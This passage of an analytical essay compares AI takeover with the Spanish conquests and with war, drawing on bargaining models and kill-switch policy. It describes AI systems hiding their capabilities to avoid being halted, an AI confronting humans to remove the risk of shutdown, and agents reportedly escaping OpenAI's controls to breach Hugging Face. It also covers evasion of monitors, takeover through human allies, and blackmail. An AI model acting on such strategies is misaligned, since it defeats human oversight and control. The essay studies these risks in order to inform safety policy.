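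By the final assault, though, the armies may have been about the same size, and the Spaniards made up at most 1.2% of the attacking force. The campaign therefore shows that somebody can arrive with hardly any power and, two years later, lead a coalition strong enough to win, rather than that 1,000 people can defeat 80,000.

Cortés is a good counterexample to the claim that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined, but only if the claim is about the start of the conquest. By the decisive battle, he had assembled something close to the power he needed.

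### Conquest as a snowball

Kokotajlo made this point himself a few months later in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020 that describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror doesn't have to beat every rival at once. Each victory brings allies to use in the next battle, and some rivals change sides without fighting.

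The conqueror also benefits from becoming a Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. If I think my neighbours are about to back Cortés, I have a reason to back him before they do.

An invented example shows how much the gain or loss from each victory matters. Suppose a force of 500 doubles with every victory because it gains more allies than it loses soldiers. After eight victories it has 128,000 people. If it grows by 10% each time, it needs 54 victories to pass 80,000. If it loses 10% each time, it has about 215 people left after eight victories.

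One person in the discussion of the talk suggested that conquest may work like an epidemic. Once the invader's advantage passes some threshold, how far the conquest spreads depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. A slightly larger advantage could then determine whether an invader only carries out a raid or builds an empire.

The evidence from Mexico fits this model fairly well. Kokotajlo estimates that 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, and after taking the capital Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring states. Dyck's review describes the same pattern in Guatemala, where Tlaxcalans and other Nahuatl-speaking warriors far outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside.

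Another participant asked why nobody has ever conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that large empires struggle with long distances, language barriers and a loss of internal cohesion. Someone else had noticed that the largest premodern empires seemed to level off at around 60 million people. The Mongols reached perhaps 110 million and split within a generation. These are rough figures from an online discussion, but the objection is serious, because the conquest of Mexico doesn't necessarily show that conquering the world is possible. AI systems might avoid some of these limits because copies of one system can share information quickly, but the Spanish and Portuguese conquests don't provide evidence about whether such copies would stay united.

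### How much of the work did disease do?

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's post was that the Aztecs and Incas fell because of smallpox. Matthew Barnett, whose later case against AI analogies is discussed above, was among those who raised it, arguing that most historians treat Old World diseases as the main cause of these conquests. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had more immunity to these diseases. Europeans did not conquer most of it until the late 19th century, even though many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs.

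Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Albuquerque. He also argued that even if the epidemics killed 90% of the population, a conqueror who seemed to have beaten a society 10,000 times larger would still have beaten one 1,000 times larger, which is remarkable. Barnett objected that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its commanders, its harvests and its ability to organise, so its power may fall by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo later suggested that the early epidemics had killed closer to half, and noted that Europe went through the Black Death without small bands of foreign adventurers taking over its governments.

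He nevertheless added a caveat to the post, saying that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct.

He described some of this reading in a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He wrote down his predictions before opening the book, which was a good way to guard against hindsight bias, although he marked his own answers and some of the questions were vague. He found that smallpox had ravaged Tlaxcala as well as the Aztecs, and that Cortés had taken control before it arrived. He put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%.

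The timing helps Kokotajlo less than he suggests. Cortés won over the Tlaxcalans and captured Moctezuma before smallpox reached the capital, but the Spaniards then had to flee the city at night, and their successful siege came after the epidemic. A 10% chance of success without disease would also mean that disease usually made the difference. For Peru, Kokotajlo concluded only that Pizarro would have done as well against a smaller, healthy population that was also in a bloody civil war, so the conquest would still have depended on chaos.

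So he should have kept the caveat, at least for Mexico and Peru. The caveat weakens his argument less than Barnett supposed, because wars and political crises are common, and an AI could wait for one. In Christiano's "going out with a bang" scenario, the AI systems turn on people during such a crisis.

### Whose conquest was it?

Kokotajlo based his predictions on William Prescott's history of the two conquests, from the 1840s. Dyck wants to end Prescott's influence on the subject. He says that scholars have spent much of the past five centuries asking a "misleading question", how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Kokotajlo asks the same question. A commenter warned him that Prescott's work was old and recommended Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) instead. Kokotajlo agreed that Restall's book was worth reading, but thought that the suggested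 modern books might be more tendentious than Prescott's.

Restall argues that native people were central participants on both sides. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summarizes his view that the conquest was in many respects "a civil war between natives". SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes him calling the result "an incomplete Spanish domination". Restall has since regretted even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances themselves.

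Another historian in Dyck's review, Stefan Rinke, thinks "the conquest of Tenochtitlan" is a more accurate name than "the conquest of Mexico". On his account, the Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful to them. He sees the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war between Mesoamerican peoples. Some of those peoples were better off for a while after their old rulers fell.

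*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education review of the same book, criticizes Restall for sometimes setting up straw men, since few modern readers believe the crudest myths. This is a fair criticism of how the book is presented, but it doesn't affect the evidence about who was in the army.

In the revisionist account, tens of thousands of local warriors who hated Tenochtitlan defeated it with help from foreigners who had horses and steel. This makes the victory much easier to understand, but it doesn't explain why the Spaniards ended up in power, a puzzle Kokotajlo had already noticed. An ambitious local ruler could have used them to defeat his enemies and then got rid of them.

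Kokotajlo's answer is partly that the Spaniards were more cunning. The arrival of more Spaniards must also have mattered, as must the epidemics that kept killing the people who might have expelled them. The Spaniards looked like weak allies in 1520, but they had a growing power behind them.

The Spaniards at first spoke none of the local languages, as one commenter on the talk pointed out. They worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour rather than replacing them. Tlaxcala kept a favoured status in return for its help, but Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards broke their treaties and dominated their former allies. Both can be true, because the Tlaxcalans were treated better than the people they had helped defeat and still lost their independence.

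Some allies recognised the danger and fought back. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala joined the conquistador Pedro de Alvarado against their neighbours, then rebelled against the Spaniards twice and lost both times. An ally with an army can in theory change sides, but the Kaqchikel had already helped to remove the other people who might have resisted.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his examples. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted there would be similar stories from the same period, searched for about 20 minutes and found Albuquerque. He argued that three such conquerors from one small corner of Europe couldn't be a coincidence, and denied that the conquistadors "had many failed attempts and a few successes".

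The search was a real test, but it was easy to pass because he was looking for successes. When an audience member asked about failures, he estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or other causes. He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

Alvarado's 1534 expedition from Guatemala to seize the northern part of the Inca empire is a well-documented failure. Many of the people he had forced to come with him died in the snow while crossing the Andes, and he arrived to find that a rival Spaniard had already founded a city at Quito. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela only from 1528 to 1556. The critic who recommended Restall added that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China, and that their hold on some of their East African ports was weak.

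Kokotajlo can reply, with some justification, that most of the failed parties never met an empire, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a small force attacks one. That reply is less convincing for Japan and China. A fair reference class would include every small European expedition of the period that met a large organised society, along with its aims and result. Without such a list, the three cases show that conquests like these are possible, but any estimate of how often they happen is a guess.

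### Guns, horses and experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the Aztecs in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to illustrate their argument that a superintelligence would win with technology people hadn't thought possible. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their comparison: "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns." A review in Book Marks' *5 reviews you need to read this week* (2025) mentions the book's parable about Aztec warriors who don't know about guns as one of its stranger passages.

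Guns are a poor explanation for the Spaniards' military advantage. Kokotajlo says that their early firearms took two minutes to reload and that most of the fighting was with swords. After reading Prescott, he decided that handheld guns hadn't mattered much. He ranked horses first, followed by steel armour and steel weapons, and thought he might have ranked the small warships Cortés had built on the lake around Tenochtitlan too low. But many Spaniards swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

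The Aztec case better supports the deeper point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the difficulty of predicting threats. Nobody in Tenochtitlan in 1518 could have predicted that cavalry charges and lake warships would threaten the city. The Aztecs learned quickly once they saw them, but they lost a battle with each lesson. According to Kokotajlo, they never quite mastered using pikes against horses.

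He draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same war, that a conqueror doesn't need astonishing technology. For AI, he suggests advances that wouldn't astonish a general, such as better targeting software, drone piloting, cyberattacks and propaganda. At the talk, he gave the example of a rifle that fires only when a camera calculates that the bullet will hit.

"Modest" may be the wrong word for the Spanish lead. One reader, citing a military historian, objected that weapons in the Americas were thousands of years behind those of farming societies in Europe and Asia. Albuquerque is a better example of a modest lead, since his enemies had gunpowder and cannons, but he only took ports. Of these conquerors, he had the smallest technological advantage and the smallest ambitions, as one would expect if the size of the lead mattered a great deal.

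Kokotajlo himself attributes the rest of the difference to experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they had better local knowledge. The Spaniards had already invaded the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for more than a century. Both had met many unfamiliar societies and knew roughly what they could get away with.

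Peru is the best evidence for this. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving and had a similar plan, while the Incas had never heard what happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush and kept obeying their emperor after his capture. The evidence from Mexico is weaker. Aztec intelligence-gathering was much better than Kokotajlo had predicted, and he couldn't decide whether Moctezuma's choices were unreasonable given what Moctezuma knew.

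If the explanation is right, the Spaniards' advantage should have shrunk as people gained experience of them, and in Peru it did. Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Manco Inca's rebellion was far more dangerous than anything Pizarro had faced at first, but by then the Spaniards held the capital.

Experience is the part of the argument that is hardest to apply to AI. Kokotajlo admits that no AI system will have taken over a world before. He suggests that superior intelligence might substitute for experience, but his evidence is about experience, and a sceptic would dispute that intelligence can replace it.

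### Was the conquest of Mexico an event?

The fall of Tenochtitlan was an event, a siege that ended on a specific date, while Spanish control of Mexico was a process that took centuries. The four dates differ greatly between the two.

| What fell | Danger starts to build | Point of no return | Main harm | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan | 1519, when Cortés lands | Uncertain, probably between late 1520 and the siege | Smallpox in 1520, then the siege of 1521 | By mid-1520, when the city rises against the Spaniards |
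| Native independence across Mexico | 1492, or 1519 at the latest | Different for each people, and unclear for most | Epidemics, forced labour and lost land over many generations | Early for the Aztecs, often later for Spain's allies |

Restall uses the term "myth of completion" for the belief that the Spaniards finished their conquest quickly. The Itzá Maya of Petén, now northern Guatemala, kept their capital, Nojpeten, until the Spaniards captured it in 1697, according to Times Higher Education's *Spanish men behaving badly in the land of the Itzá Maya*. That was 176 years after Tenochtitlan fell. In 1847, according to a passage on the blog Far Outliers (2012), the Maya in Yucatán pushed the colonial frontier back to where it had been in the 16th century, and some independent Maya states lasted into the early 20th century.

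Kokotajlo answers that invaders can gain control long after the defenders have been defeated. He argues that the "window of opportunity" for resistance matters more, and that it closes at the point of no return. The invaders have won by then, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive.

However, it is hard to say when the Aztecs lost their chance to stay independent. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later post on the same analogy, argues that they could easily have beaten Cortés but had no realistic long-term chance against a determined European effort. On that view, the point of no return may have come before he landed. The Maya had much longer to resist. The critic of Prescott thought they were more resilient because they were already politically fragmented. The Aztec and Inca empires each had a capital and a ruler that invaders could seize,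 and a tribute system they could take over.

### What carries over to AI

The conquests do weaken the argument that a takeover is impossible because an AI would start with few resources. When other people have reasons to help a conqueror, its initial share of the world's resources is a poor predictor of what it can achieve. An AI with a modest lead in technology or strategy might therefore become dangerous sooner than we would expect from its total power alone.

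The conquerors' local allies are the most useful part of the comparison. Kokotajlo suggests imagining one group of humans with AI advisers fighting another group without them, rather than humans fighting robots. The advised side wins, and by the end its advisers are the real rulers. He said in his talk that an AI takeover would probably be mostly non-military.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe AI systems getting human help, although their Aztec comparison is about guns. They suggest that AI systems might begin by paying or blackmailing people, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They point to Truth Terminal, an AI account on X that asked its followers for money and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This example shows that an AI can raise money from people who know it is an AI, though that is far less than recruiting an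 army.

*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds a reason why an early attempt might fail. Cortés could have waited for a larger force, but another Spaniard might then have taken Mexico first. Rival AI systems could face the same pressure and strike before they were ready, which would give humans a chance to win. This requires several systems with different goals and a fear of falling behind, because a single system could wait until it was ready.

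Other features of the conquests don't carry over to AI. Smallpox spread without anyone planning it, but an AI would have to create a comparable epidemic deliberately. Barnett thought this possibility deserved its own study, separate from any lesson about clever conquerors. The Spaniards also had ships and a homeland that the Aztecs couldn't reach, whereas AI systems run in data centres on human territory. And people have been publishing warnings about AI takeover for decades, while the Incas knew nothing about the conquest of Mexico.

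A warning may not be enough if each group has a good reason to make its own deal. The Tlaxcalans had a powerful enemy next door, and the Spaniards offering to help were few, had just lost a battle and needed somewhere to recover. A government that is losing a war could see an AI system in much the same way.

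## How would an AI takeover differ from a war or an invasion?

Most disputes between states never become wars. Two governments may want the same province, but fighting over it would kill people and damage the province, so they usually threaten each other and then settle. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen even though they harm both sides so much. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's answer, the bargaining model of war, to humans and AI systems in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025).

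Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks there is a significant chance that such systems and humans would go to war, because the usual reasons for peace would be weak or missing. This is the strongest case for comparing an AI takeover to a war, because it depends on the incentives of the two sides and not on whether AI resembles the conquistadors or any other invader.

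### Why peace is usually possible

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans and AI systems want the same resources, worth 100 in total. Humans would have a 0.6 probability of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to humans and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the AI systems. Humans should accept any peaceful split that gives them more than 50, and the AI systems should accept any that gives them more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for humans. So any split that gives humans between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than fighting. The range is 20 wide because the two sides would lose a total of 20 from the fighting.

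War becomes likely when the two sides disagree too much about their chances of winning. In a case where they are dividing 100 units and each would lose 10 by fighting, humans who put their chance at 0.6 expect 50 from a war and won't accept less. If the AI systems put their own chance at 0.7, they expect 60 and will leave humans at most 40, so no split satisfies both sides. If the AI systems put their chance at 0.5, the disagreement is small enough that any split giving humans between 50 and 60 would work.

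Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree widely about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. Humans and AI have never fought a war, so neither side has a record to learn from, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. AI systems may also read the same evidence differently. Some people assume that software will always obey, so they would put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and, in the example, demand at least 90 of the 100.

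States often exaggerate their strength, but an AI system might have reason to hide its own. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. If highly capable AIs are not too common, and hiding takes little effort and is hard enough to detect, all of them hide their capabilities, including the aligned ones, because they also value continuing to operate. Humans would then overestimate their chance of victory, and catching an AI hiding its capabilities would not prove that it meant any harm.

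### A rival that keeps getting stronger

Two sides can agree exactly on their odds of winning a war and still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose the resources are worth 100 a year for three years, and the winner of a war takes all that remains. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Humans have a 0.6 chance of winning in the first year, but only 0.2 after that.

Fighting at once is worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to humans. If they choose peace, they can get at most the full 100 in the first year. After that, the AI systems could fight for the remaining 200 and expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, so they would leave humans no more than 50. Peace is therefore worth at most 150 to humans, and they do better by attacking in the first year.

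The war is worth 110 to the AI systems, so a deal that gave them 120 over the three years and humans 180 would be better for both sides. But humans can't rely on that deal, because from the second year the AI systems could get more by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state using force to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

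The size of the shift in odds makes a large difference. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 0.5 after the first year, peace could be worth as much as 210 to them, and they would have no reason to attack. In this example, they would have a reason only if their chance fell below 0.3. Goldstein notes that rational opponents may be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually. He worries that AI capabilities could instead jump unpredictably, or grow faster and faster as AI systems improve their successors.

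In this scenario humans start the war, whereas in most AI takeover scenarios the AI systems do. The AI systems could foresee the attack and strike first, but they would be responding to what humans were about to do. Goldstein adds that political leaders might start a conflict with AI systems to distract voters from job losses, a motive unrelated to bargaining.

### Cities, civilians and other limits

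Goldstein's third cause of war affects how bad a war would get. Wars often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a river, a border or the line between soldiers and civilians. Each side holds back because it expects the other to. These stopping places are focal points, or Schelling points, like the ones that helped Cortés gather allies.

He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, limited war is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too.

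Humans would probably have little reason to expect an AI opponent to match their restraint. A government can promise to spare enemy cities if the enemy spares its own, but AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. A ban on biological weapons would protect people but wouldn't benefit the AI systems. Data centres may also be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack the AI systems without killing other people.

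Goldstein suggests creating some of the missing symmetry, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about its borders. This might limit a war, but an AI state with its own power stations and factories would also depend less on humans, who would lose some of the leverage that might have kept the peace.

### When one side is far stronger

The model covers only a middle range of AI power. Goldstein says that systems much weaker than humans would pose little risk, and that systems much stronger would make strategic models pointless, just as nobody needs one to explain why people step on anthills. The arithmetic still works for the much stronger systems, but humans would get almost nothing. If humans had a 1% chance of winning and the AI would lose only 0.5 by fighting, the AI would leave them at most 1.5 of the 100.

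One commenter on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that the middle range is as wide as Goldstein assumes. If AI passes through it in a year or two, humans may have no time to bargain. Another commenter rejected the idea of AI and humanity as two rivals, because "You can't negotiate with a hurricane". The comparison fits a system that nobody can communicate with or threaten. But a hurricane doesn't depend on people, so the comparison fits less well while an AI still needs them to keep it running.

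A peaceful settlement isn't necessarily safe either. After the power shift in the three-year example, when humans have a 0.2 chance of winning a war, any yearly split that gave them between 10 and 30 would be better for both sides than fighting over that year's 100. Humans would avoid war but lose most of what they had. If that included the power to decide their own future, this would be an AI takeover without any fighting.

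Mohseni develops this point formally. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI existed. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up resources to them only if they supply something it needs or could damage it.

Suppose that humans need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If 10% of the AI's output depends on human cooperation and humans could destroy another 15%, they have enough leverage to get their 20%. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive while the damage humans could do stays the same, they could destroy only 1.5% of its output, and their total leverage falls to 11.5%. Humans might need a smaller share by then, because technology would make their resources go further, but that share might not shrink fast enough.

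Matthew Barnett has argued, by contrast, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. The disagreement is therefore about how much the AI wants. An AI with limited goals could leave humans alone and give up little by doing so, while one that could always use more land and energy would outbid humans for both without using force.

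### Humans build the other side

Humans can keep AI weak because the companies that build the systems can decline to make the next one. Sparta had no such option with Athens, which built its own ships.

This difference favours humans, but training may not give a system the goals its developers want. Humans are also causing the power shift that is dangerous in the bargaining model, and the companies doing it expect to profit. In Mohseni's model, people halt AI development if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. Halting protects them, but it can also cost both sides benefits they would have shared. A promise that the AI could not break would avoid this loss, and humans are most likely to get one while they can still threaten to stop development.

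### Inside the economy and dependent on it

An invading army has to cross a border, and it usually gets weaker as it moves further from home. AI systems would already be at work in banks, hospitals and power companies. That would give them access no foreign army has had at the start of a war, and attacking them would also harm the people who rely on them.

The damage a war would do affects who would start it. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a study of conflict between a rising and a declining state, restates a standard result that the threat of a growing rival leads to war unless fighting would do enough damage to the declining side. In the three-year example, suppose humans would lose 40 in a war instead of 10, because their hospitals and food supply run on AI. Fighting in the first year would then be worth 140 to them, less than the 150 they could get from the best peace.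 Dependence on AI therefore makes a human first strike less likely and a quiet loss of power more likely.

AI systems also depend on people, who still provide their chips, electricity and repairs. This dependence is humans' best protection for now, and it is why the AI in AI 2027 waits to attack until robots can run the economy. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans, as well as how capable the systems are. A very capable AI that would shut down within a month if people stopped working is in a weaker position than a less capable one with its own supply chain.

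Human control over the hardware may also give an AI a motive to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that cares only about its own reward, earns one unit per step, and values each step 1% less than the one before. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI. Seizing control would remove that risk and be worth 99 units, minus any losses from the seizure. The AI therefore gains by confronting humans unless it would lose more than about 49 units in doing so. If humans never shut it down, cooperating would be worth 100 units, and the AI would have nothing to gain from a fight.

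The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt could fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI would need slightly more than a 50% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if trying had no other downside. So an off-switch provokes a takeover attempt only from an AI that expects to win, and good security can make it expect to lose. Negotiating over the switch would be difficult because, as Goldstein points out, an AI that accepts one has already given up power.

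### Soldiers that can be copied

An army that loses half its soldiers may need years to replace them, but an AI system can replace lost copies as soon as it finds enough computers. A government therefore could not wear down an AI opponent by destroying individual copies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the related point that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so unplugging one would not shut them down.

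Copying has disadvantages for the AI too. Identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one should work on the rest. Developers can run a model through thousands of tests before release, which no general could do with an enemy officer. The copies also need suitable chips, and in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would not run without valid authorisation. Those chips would make it much harder for an AI to spread to new computers, provided every country making advanced chips took part and nobody found a way around the locks. Copying probably favours the AI in a long conflict and favours humans during testing.

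### One party or many?

Barnett thinks people who talk about "the AI" taking over overlook how hard it would be for a billion copies of some future model to agree on a plan, keep it secret and hold on to power afterwards. Human plotters struggle with all three. He expects AI systems to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but thinks they are more likely to get it lawfully, as institutions adapt to them, than by a sudden attack.

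Critics reply that copies of one model would cooperate much more easily than people do, because they start with the same values and a developer can update millions of them at once. Some worry about one system that improves itself and then makes helpers designed to obey it, and don't expect a group of equals. They also point out that an AI that obeyed the law even when it would gain by breaking it would already be largely aligned, so Barnett can't take such obedience for granted.

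There is a little evidence that AI agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend. Axios reports that in 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a small group, and running a country would require far more agents to agree on far more.

Goldstein sketches how AI systems might learn to act together on a larger scale. They could begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and later set up forces for mutual protection. War wouldn't require a full AI government, because poorly coordinated systems could still fight a guerrilla war inside an existing state. A reader of the post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither humans nor AI systems would be a unified party. Goldstein acknowledged that his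 paper discusses this question for AI systems but doesn't resolve it.

A takeover might not need any coordination. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. To stop the misaligned systems from spreading, monitors have to take at least 20% of their resources on average. Monitors that catch half of the offenders and confiscate 80% from each would take 40% on average, which is more than enough.

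But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too, and the monitors will catch fewer offenders as misalignment spreads. With these numbers, the penalty becomes too weak to deter offenders once half of the population is misaligned, and the misaligned systems then take over without having to plan anything or know about each other. Barnett's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden uprising by billions of AI systems, but it gives little reason to doubt a slow loss of control.

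Humans would not act as one party either. The Spaniards in Mexico benefited from local rivalries, and an AI could too. If several countries can supply the chips or electricity that an AI needs, Mohseni shows that they will undercut each other until each receives only what it would get without a deal. Humans could therefore gain almost nothing from supplying something the AI badly needs. A group that controlled the only source could hold out for more, but it would not have to share the proceeds with everyone else.

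### No declaration, front or surrender

A country usually knows when another country has invaded it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, tested what officials might do without that knowledge. In four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, participants played a committee of the president's most senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. Rogue AI agents had carried out the attack, but the participants had to work out who was responsible. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

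Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had caused the attack, because it had already spread through so many systems. The exercise gives some evidence of how hard people would find it to choose a response, but none that an AI could spread so far, because the organisers wrote that into the scenario. A government that blamed the wrong country could start an ordinary war while the AI continued unopposed.

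An AI takeover would have no front line. Generals can usually see on a map whether they are losing ground, but a loss of control over software may look like a series of unrelated faults. A surrender requires someone with the authority to make the other fighters stop, and it's unclear who could do that for a scattered set of AI copies. An AI that already controlled what it needed would also have no reason to ask humans to surrender.

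All of this favours the AI, because people may recognise the takeover only after the point of no return. But secrecy also limits the AI in the meantime, since it can't openly seize a power station if it wants its actions to look like ordinary faults. Governments can also pass laws in advance that let them act without identifying an enemy. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow officials to act in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. Officials would still need to trace the action to a particular model, but they wouldn't have to decide whether anyone was at war.

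### Handing over the keys

In *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Duncan Sabien argues that superintelligent AI systems won't need to seize control of important infrastructure, because people will give it to them "willingly and enthusiastically". The essay discusses how an AI could get the means to harm people, but sets aside why it would want to. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants humanity to stop developing more powerful AI before it becomes uncontrollable.

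An AI that performs better than the alternatives saves its users time and money, so they connect it to more of their work. In 2016, Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. People soon come to expect such savings, and giving them up looks like a loss. AI safety researchers once debated how strictly developers would isolate an advanced system from the outside world. Developers instead let their models write and run code, and customers rushed to connect them to their own tools. The system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably be the best one available, and by the same reasoning it will already be running much of the economy.

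Sabien then imagines two investment firms with equally good AI systems. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the AI without checking and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm makes much more money. The same pressure would push companies and governments in other fields to stop checking their AI's recommendations.

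That conclusion is too strong for fields where mistakes are expensive. A careful firm can outlast a reckless one whose AI makes a single ruinous trade, and regulators can require every firm to make checks so that none loses business by doing so. The example is most convincing where the AI has been right for years and the checks seem to find nothing.

The handover becomes hard to reverse because people compare every proposal with the present. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a standard that was recently acceptable, but patients' families would see it as killing 100 people a week. Each better system makes going back harder to accept. In terms of the four dates, the danger builds while everyone is benefiting, and the point of no return could pass while people are arguing about costs.

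### Would people agree to a shutdown?

Sabien calls the common suggestion that we could always turn the AI off a "fabricated option". He accepts that it is physically possible but doesn't believe people would agree to do it in time. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, so Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. The New York blackout of 2003 lasted 29 hours, affected about 50 million people and may have killed as many as 90. Anyone proposing to cause a similar blackout deliberately would face fierce opposition.

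The Edison case is weak evidence, because a tribute to an inventor is a very poor reason to risk lives. The blackout is more useful, because it gives a rough idea of how many people a shutdown would kill. The same death rate across eight billion people would mean about 14,400 deaths. Even if the true number were a thousand times higher, a 1% chance of preventing human extinction would justify the shutdown, because it would save 80 million lives in expectation. The obstacle is convincing enough people that the chance is that high, and Sabien rightly emphasises that no authority has the trust of every political side and every major country.

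In the spring of 2020, however, many governments accepted enormous economic costs because of COVID-19, closing schools, businesses and borders within weeks. But the virus was already visibly killing people, and no business depended on it. A misaligned AI that behaved well until the last moment would give governments no such warning, and millions of people would be using it.

The essay also treats a shutdown as one enormous act, like turning off the internet. Stopping a single company's model is much easier and has political support. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act together. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, and authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to do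 so. President Trump has said that we will "always have something to stop them".

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already include obligations for developers to assess and reduce the threat of losing control of AI. In August 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the federal government to help build the tools for deliberately pacing development, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Lieu acknowledges that none of the federal bills had yet made the companies properly accountable.

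Permission to stop a system helps little if nobody uses it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The company would have lost one evaluation by stopping, without having to persuade Congress or turn off a hospital, but the people responsible still judged the evidence too weak.

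OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a sensible answer to Sabien's worry about indecision, because the default is now to pause. But the procedure only helps if the alarm goes off, and Axios also describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring in which half of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials.

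A worldwide shutdown remains much harder. Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher, examined turning off the global internet as one of three ways the United States might counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He found major barriers, expected it to disrupt essential services, and thought it probably wouldn't work completely. So Sabien's pessimism is justified for an AI that has already spread widely and that hospitals and power companies can't do without, but premature for a model that still runs in its developer's data centres. Shutting down that model would cause much less disruption, although the evidence for doing so is also likely to be weaker.

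## Are coups, hired armies and trading companies closer matches?

AI systems would already be working inside the societies they took over, so a better analogy than an invasion might be a case in which the people who lost power had employed, invited or at least tolerated those who took it.

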